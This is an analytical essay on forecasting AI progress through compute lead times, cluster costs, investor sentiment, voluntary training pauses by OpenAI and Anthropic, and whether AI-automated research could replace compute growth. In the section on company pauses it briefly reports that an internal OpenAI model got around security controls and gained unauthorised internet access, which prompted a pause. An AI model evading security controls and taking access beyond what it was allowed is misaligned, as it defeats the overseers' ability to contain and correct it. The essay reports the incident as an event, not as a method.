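Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold increase at once, but nobody knows how much revenue it would bring, so they are more likely to build one stage and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Longer lead times make them wait longer at each stage.

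OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2x a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch estimated that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. Epoch's estimate is that lead times grow by a year with each tenfold increase in compute. Reaching $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would delay the date by less than two years. Epoch gets five because it lets the delays accumulate. It also wrote that lead times might grow by only 4 months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", which doesn't match its estimate of a year. The argument that lead times will lengthen is much stronger than the estimate of 2035.

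OpenAI's spending has grown faster since then. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 spending, compared with 2.2 times in Epoch's calculation. Companies can also shorten lead times by building faster, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and by applying for permits before the money is available.

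Developers can also get around the wait by renting compute. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's estimates of labs' shares of compute suggest that much more is available to rent. But renting only moves existing chips from one company to another. Lead times still limit the world's total, and they will limit the leading developers more directly as other companies have fewer chips left to rent out.

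Epoch expected lead times to affect the stock of chips before they affected training runs. A developer could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of its chips for training. That would leave fewer for experiments, so algorithmic progress could slow while training compute kept growing.

### Who pays after 2028?

Another argument for a slowdown, which circulated among AI forecasters in 2025, is that the largest training clusters may become too expensive. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, like those that trained the largest models of 2024, cost about $4 billion to $5 billion. OpenAI's cluster in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips, would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At that growth rate, about 2.35x a year, a cluster would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. One company might just manage the first, but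 probably not the second unless AI has become enormously profitable by then.

If funding stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4x a year. The computing power of the largest clusters would rise about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4x a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

That wait could be shorter. Chip makers' profit margins could fall, which would make compute cheaper once, and the largest companies' budgets would probably keep growing with the economy. Growth of about 1.55x a year would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. But growth could also be slower, because companies' spending on chips pays for much of the research that improves them.

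The argument depends on AI not becoming a huge commercial success before 2028, and recent revenue growth makes that less certain. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. A company growing that fast can raise more money than a forecaster in 2025 would have assumed. Because funding depends partly on capability, the input and conversion assumptions can fail together, even though they look separate in a compute model. If models stop improving as expected, customers pay less, investors provide less money, and compute grows more slowly.

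### The case for 2030

Epoch's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic. It examines compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, and finds no single compelling reason for the trends to stop before 2030. If they continue, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest at the time of writing. The cluster would cost about $200 billion, far below the $770 billion in the funding argument, and training would need gigawatts of power. AI companies' revenue had been tripling every year, and at that rate it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

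The report treats data as a solvable problem. High-quality human text is running short, but developers can train on images, video and reasoning generated by models. Getting enough power at one site is harder, so developers would spread large training runs over several data centres.

Investors keep funding more compute partly because they expect valuable capabilities, and forecasters expect those capabilities because compute keeps growing. The forecast can be right as long as investment and expected capabilities continue to support each other, but an outside shock to either could weaken both. This makes the forecast less certain than five separate inputs on trend would suggest.

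Epoch's two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the lead-time argument is mainly about how much compute a developer owns, while *AI in 2030* is about whether the largest run can keep growing. The remaining disagreement is also modest for near-term forecasts. Over five years, training compute grows 3,125-fold at 5x a year and 243-fold at 3x a year. The difference is about 1.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly one year of progress at the rates Epoch measured. It becomes much larger for dates in the late 2030s, because by then compute might be growing only 1.4x or 1.5x a year.

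*AI in 2030* also lists the most credible reasons for the trends to change: investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research. Within about two months in autumn 2026, investor sentiment turned, regulation became more likely, and evidence appeared of faster research inside AI companies.

### Pauses that companies chose

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

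On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model from November until at least January. He said no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale internal research continues and that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security in January.

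A six-week delay is small compared with the trend. At 5x a year, training compute grows by about 20% in six weeks. Chips also keep arriving during a pause, so the delayed run can use more of them than it could have in November, and Anthropic may recover part of the lost time. Unlike a shortage of chips, a pause in training delays models while the stock of compute available to later runs keeps growing.

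Outsiders can't confirm even the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day when pre-training starts. It also notes that the company's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. That disclosure makes the delay more believable, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but it weakens the claim that the announcement on 30 November was a new slowdown.

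Amodei wants the law to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of developers and governments, and proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successor, except for safety work. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers this kind of rule to a limit on compute, as he does blocks on models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

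A cap on compute would appear in the data behind a compute model, but a capability threshold would not. Developers could keep buying chips while regulators blocked the training or use of stronger models, so compute would stay on trend and a forecast based on it would give dates that were too early. Test scores for released models would flatten, but a forecaster couldn't tell from the scores whether the technology had stalled or regulators had held it back.

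The voluntary rule is much weaker than the proposed law. In the critical response *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach dangerous capabilities. The voluntary rule's fourteen days per generation would add 84 days in total. The proposed legal period would add 12 to 18 months if every generation had to wait and nobody could use the time to prepare the next step.

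### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more pessimistic at the same time. On 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections, the main index of semiconductor shares fell by as much as 11.2%. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) linked the fall to voters' rejection of data centres. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) also mentions local ballot measures restricting data centres, and reports that seven of the largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a month and a half.

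By 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, had briefly fallen 20% below its October record, and investors were increasingly worried about debt. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that the yield on bonds due in 2031 from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had risen to almost 18%. At that rate, borrowing to build more data centres makes little sense unless the chips rent for very high prices. This matters for the leading developers too, since Anthropic gets some of its compute from CoreWeave. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports record costs for insuring against default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave.

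Share prices don't measure chip deliveries, however. In the same week, Dell, which makes AI servers, raised its annual revenue and profit forecasts for the third time that year. Its rival HPE had just raised its revenue outlook, and customers of both companies were still ordering. Anthropic had also raised more than $80 billion on the stock market a few days earlier, although its shares soon fell below their first price. These facts are strong evidence that raising money for AI has become more expensive, but much weaker evidence that companies will build less in 2027.

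The stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. The table assumes that chip sales grew 2.5x a year until then, that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, and that no chips are retired.

| Spending on AI chips | Growth of the stock in the first year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| keeps rising at the recent pace | 2.5x | 16x |
| stays level | 1.9x | 5x |
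| halves, then stays level | 1.4x | 3x |

Even if a crash halved spending, the world would have three times as much AI computing power three years later. That would be far below the trend, though, and a forecast that assumed 16x growth would be wrong by 0.7 orders of magnitude in compute alone.

Opposition to construction could have a similar effect, more slowly. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that UBS analysts estimated construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States expects to add in 2028. If the world lost 30% of its new chips that year, the total stock of chips would grow about 2.05x instead of 2.5x. At the usual growth rate, it would take under three months to make up the difference. One such year would barely change a timeline, but the same loss every year, with fewer new projects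 starting, would matter more.

A data centre that opens in 2028 needs land, power and finance well before then, so a financial or physical slowdown should show up in construction plans a year or two before it affects models. A deliberate pause can start on the day a company discovers a problem, and trends in chip sales would not predict it.

### Forecasters and investors

Forecasters did not lower their expectations for AI progress when chip shares fell sharply on 5 November. That day, METR published the report on Anthropic that led Lifland and colleagues to move their dates earlier, and Epoch AI still expected the compute trends to last through 2030.

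Investors and AI Futures were answering different questions. Investors were pricing future profits, debt and regulation, and a share price can fall because competition is costly even if AI arrives sooner. AI Futures also deliberately left out voluntary pauses and new laws. Forecasters can reasonably ignore the fall in share prices for dates in 2027, because companies have already installed or paid for most of the chips involved. But they should probably have moved dates in the mid-2030s a little later in response.

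### Could AI research replace compute growth?

If compute stopped growing, progress would have to come from better software, which AI systems might develop themselves. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems doing research, and those systems can find still better algorithms. People who expect a software-only feedback loop think this could speed up progress without any new chips.

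The equation for algorithmic progress from earlier can show when that would happen. Let research input combine labour L and experimental compute E, with weights s and 1 − s:

input = L^s · E^(1−s)

Suppose compute is fixed and AI does all the research labour. When software becomes A times as efficient, the same chips can run A times as much labour, so L grows in proportion to A while E stays the same. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

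A^(sλ − β)

If s × (λ/β) is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and progress speeds up as software improves. If it is less than 1, progress slows down, because the additional researchers can't make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

Both numbers are uncertain. Davidson set λ/β to 1.25, while Whitfill and colleagues based their model on an estimate of 0.95. Kwa gave research labour a weight of 12% to 35%. The table shows how much software efficiency would improve in the five years after compute stopped growing. The calculation uses a starting rate of 3x a year for software and a β of 1, which was chosen for illustration.

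| Weight on research labour | λ/β = 0.95 | λ/β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6x | 6x |
| 35% | 10x | 12x |
| 80% | 33x | 243x |
| 100% | 128x | without limit after 3.6 years |

Steady progress at 3x a year would give 243x over five years. With Kwa's highest weight on labour, software improves only 10x to 12x, so progress fades quickly even though AI researchers keep multiplying. Sustaining the recent rate with flat compute would require a labour weight of 80% and the higher value of λ/β. The bottom right cell is outside the range where the formula makes sense, since no real process improves without limit, but it shows why small differences in these parameters lead people to opposite conclusions.

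### The compute bottleneck

Sceptics of the loop argue that experiments limit AI research more than ideas do. A thousand AI researchers with the same chips as before can propose many more experiments, but they can't run the extra ones. AI researchers also use chips, so a company has to divide its supply between running researchers, running experiments and serving customers. *AI in 2030* similarly argues that the most important algorithmic advances have been methods that make use of more compute, and that finding them seems to require compute as well. Epoch AI calls this a key uncertainty and accepts that capabilities could improve faster if compute isn't a bottleneck.

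The formula may even overstate the strength of the loop, because it lets labour substitute for experiments at a constant rate. A researcher who has thought carefully about a question may learn almost nothing more until the next result arrives. The labour weight would then shrink as AI labour became more plentiful.

A defender could reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes a tenth of the compute, a company can run ten times as many such experiments on the same chips. If this were true of all useful experiments, the weight on labour would no longer matter, and the table's last row would apply. It is probably true of some, since researchers can answer many questions about training methods with small models. Other questions arise only at the size of the largest models. Those experiments don't come to need less compute,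 because developers want to know what happens at the frontier, which keeps moving.

AI does well in some research where experiments take very little compute. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits by repeatedly proposing a design and getting a score from an automatic evaluator, without human input between rounds. Some of the circuits were at least ten times as efficient as published ones. The evaluator only had to score a circuit design, whereas scoring a new AI training method requires training a model, so research on training methods lacks the same advantage.

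METR tentatively found that AI use caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. This is the most direct evidence on AI research itself, and it suggests that labour has a larger weight than Kwa assumed. But Anthropic's compute was growing quickly at the time, so its AI researchers had more and more chips for experiments. The acceleration might have been much smaller with a fixed supply of chips.

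Amodei's position suggests that the loop is not yet complete. Tech Trenches reports that he thinks today's models still need people to develop the next generation, but that this could change soon. He has a commercial interest in predicting this change, since it supports his case for regulation and advertises his company's models. Still, the 14-day rule would be pointless if he thought AI contributed nothing to building the next model.

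### How much software could make up

As a rough guide, if the 1.7x speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report applied entirely to software, algorithmic progress would rise from 3x a year to about 6.5x. In the compute-anchor illustration, Grok 4 was six orders of magnitude short of the requirement.

| Physical compute | Software | Years to cover six orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
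| grows 3.6x a year | 3x a year | 5.8 |
| stops growing | 3x a year | 12.6 |
| stops growing | 6.5x a year | 7.4 |
| grows 3.6x a year | 6.5x a year | 4.4 |

A speed-up of this size would make up for most of the lost compute growth if it lasted. The dispute about experiments is over whether it could last. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues derived, software progress would slow along with compute growth, and the third row would be far too optimistic.

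The last row shows the opposite error. If compute keeps growing and AI also speeds up research, forecasts that extend today's trends will give dates that are too late. A compute model with fixed algorithmic progress, a straight line through time horizons and a panel that extrapolates the past would all share this error, just as Cotra and Davidson both underestimated algorithmic progress. In this example the error is only 1.4 years because the speed-up stays at 1.7x. If the speed-up kept growing, as Davidson's model and the AI Futures Project's model assume, the error would grow too.

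In a chip shortage, AI can still improve software on existing chips, but the proposed 60 to 90 day wait for each new generation of AI would slow this loop however many chips a company has. Such rules therefore matter more than the price of CoreWeave's bonds to forecasters who think software can make up for lost compute, while the bonds matter more to those who think experiments are the bottleneck.
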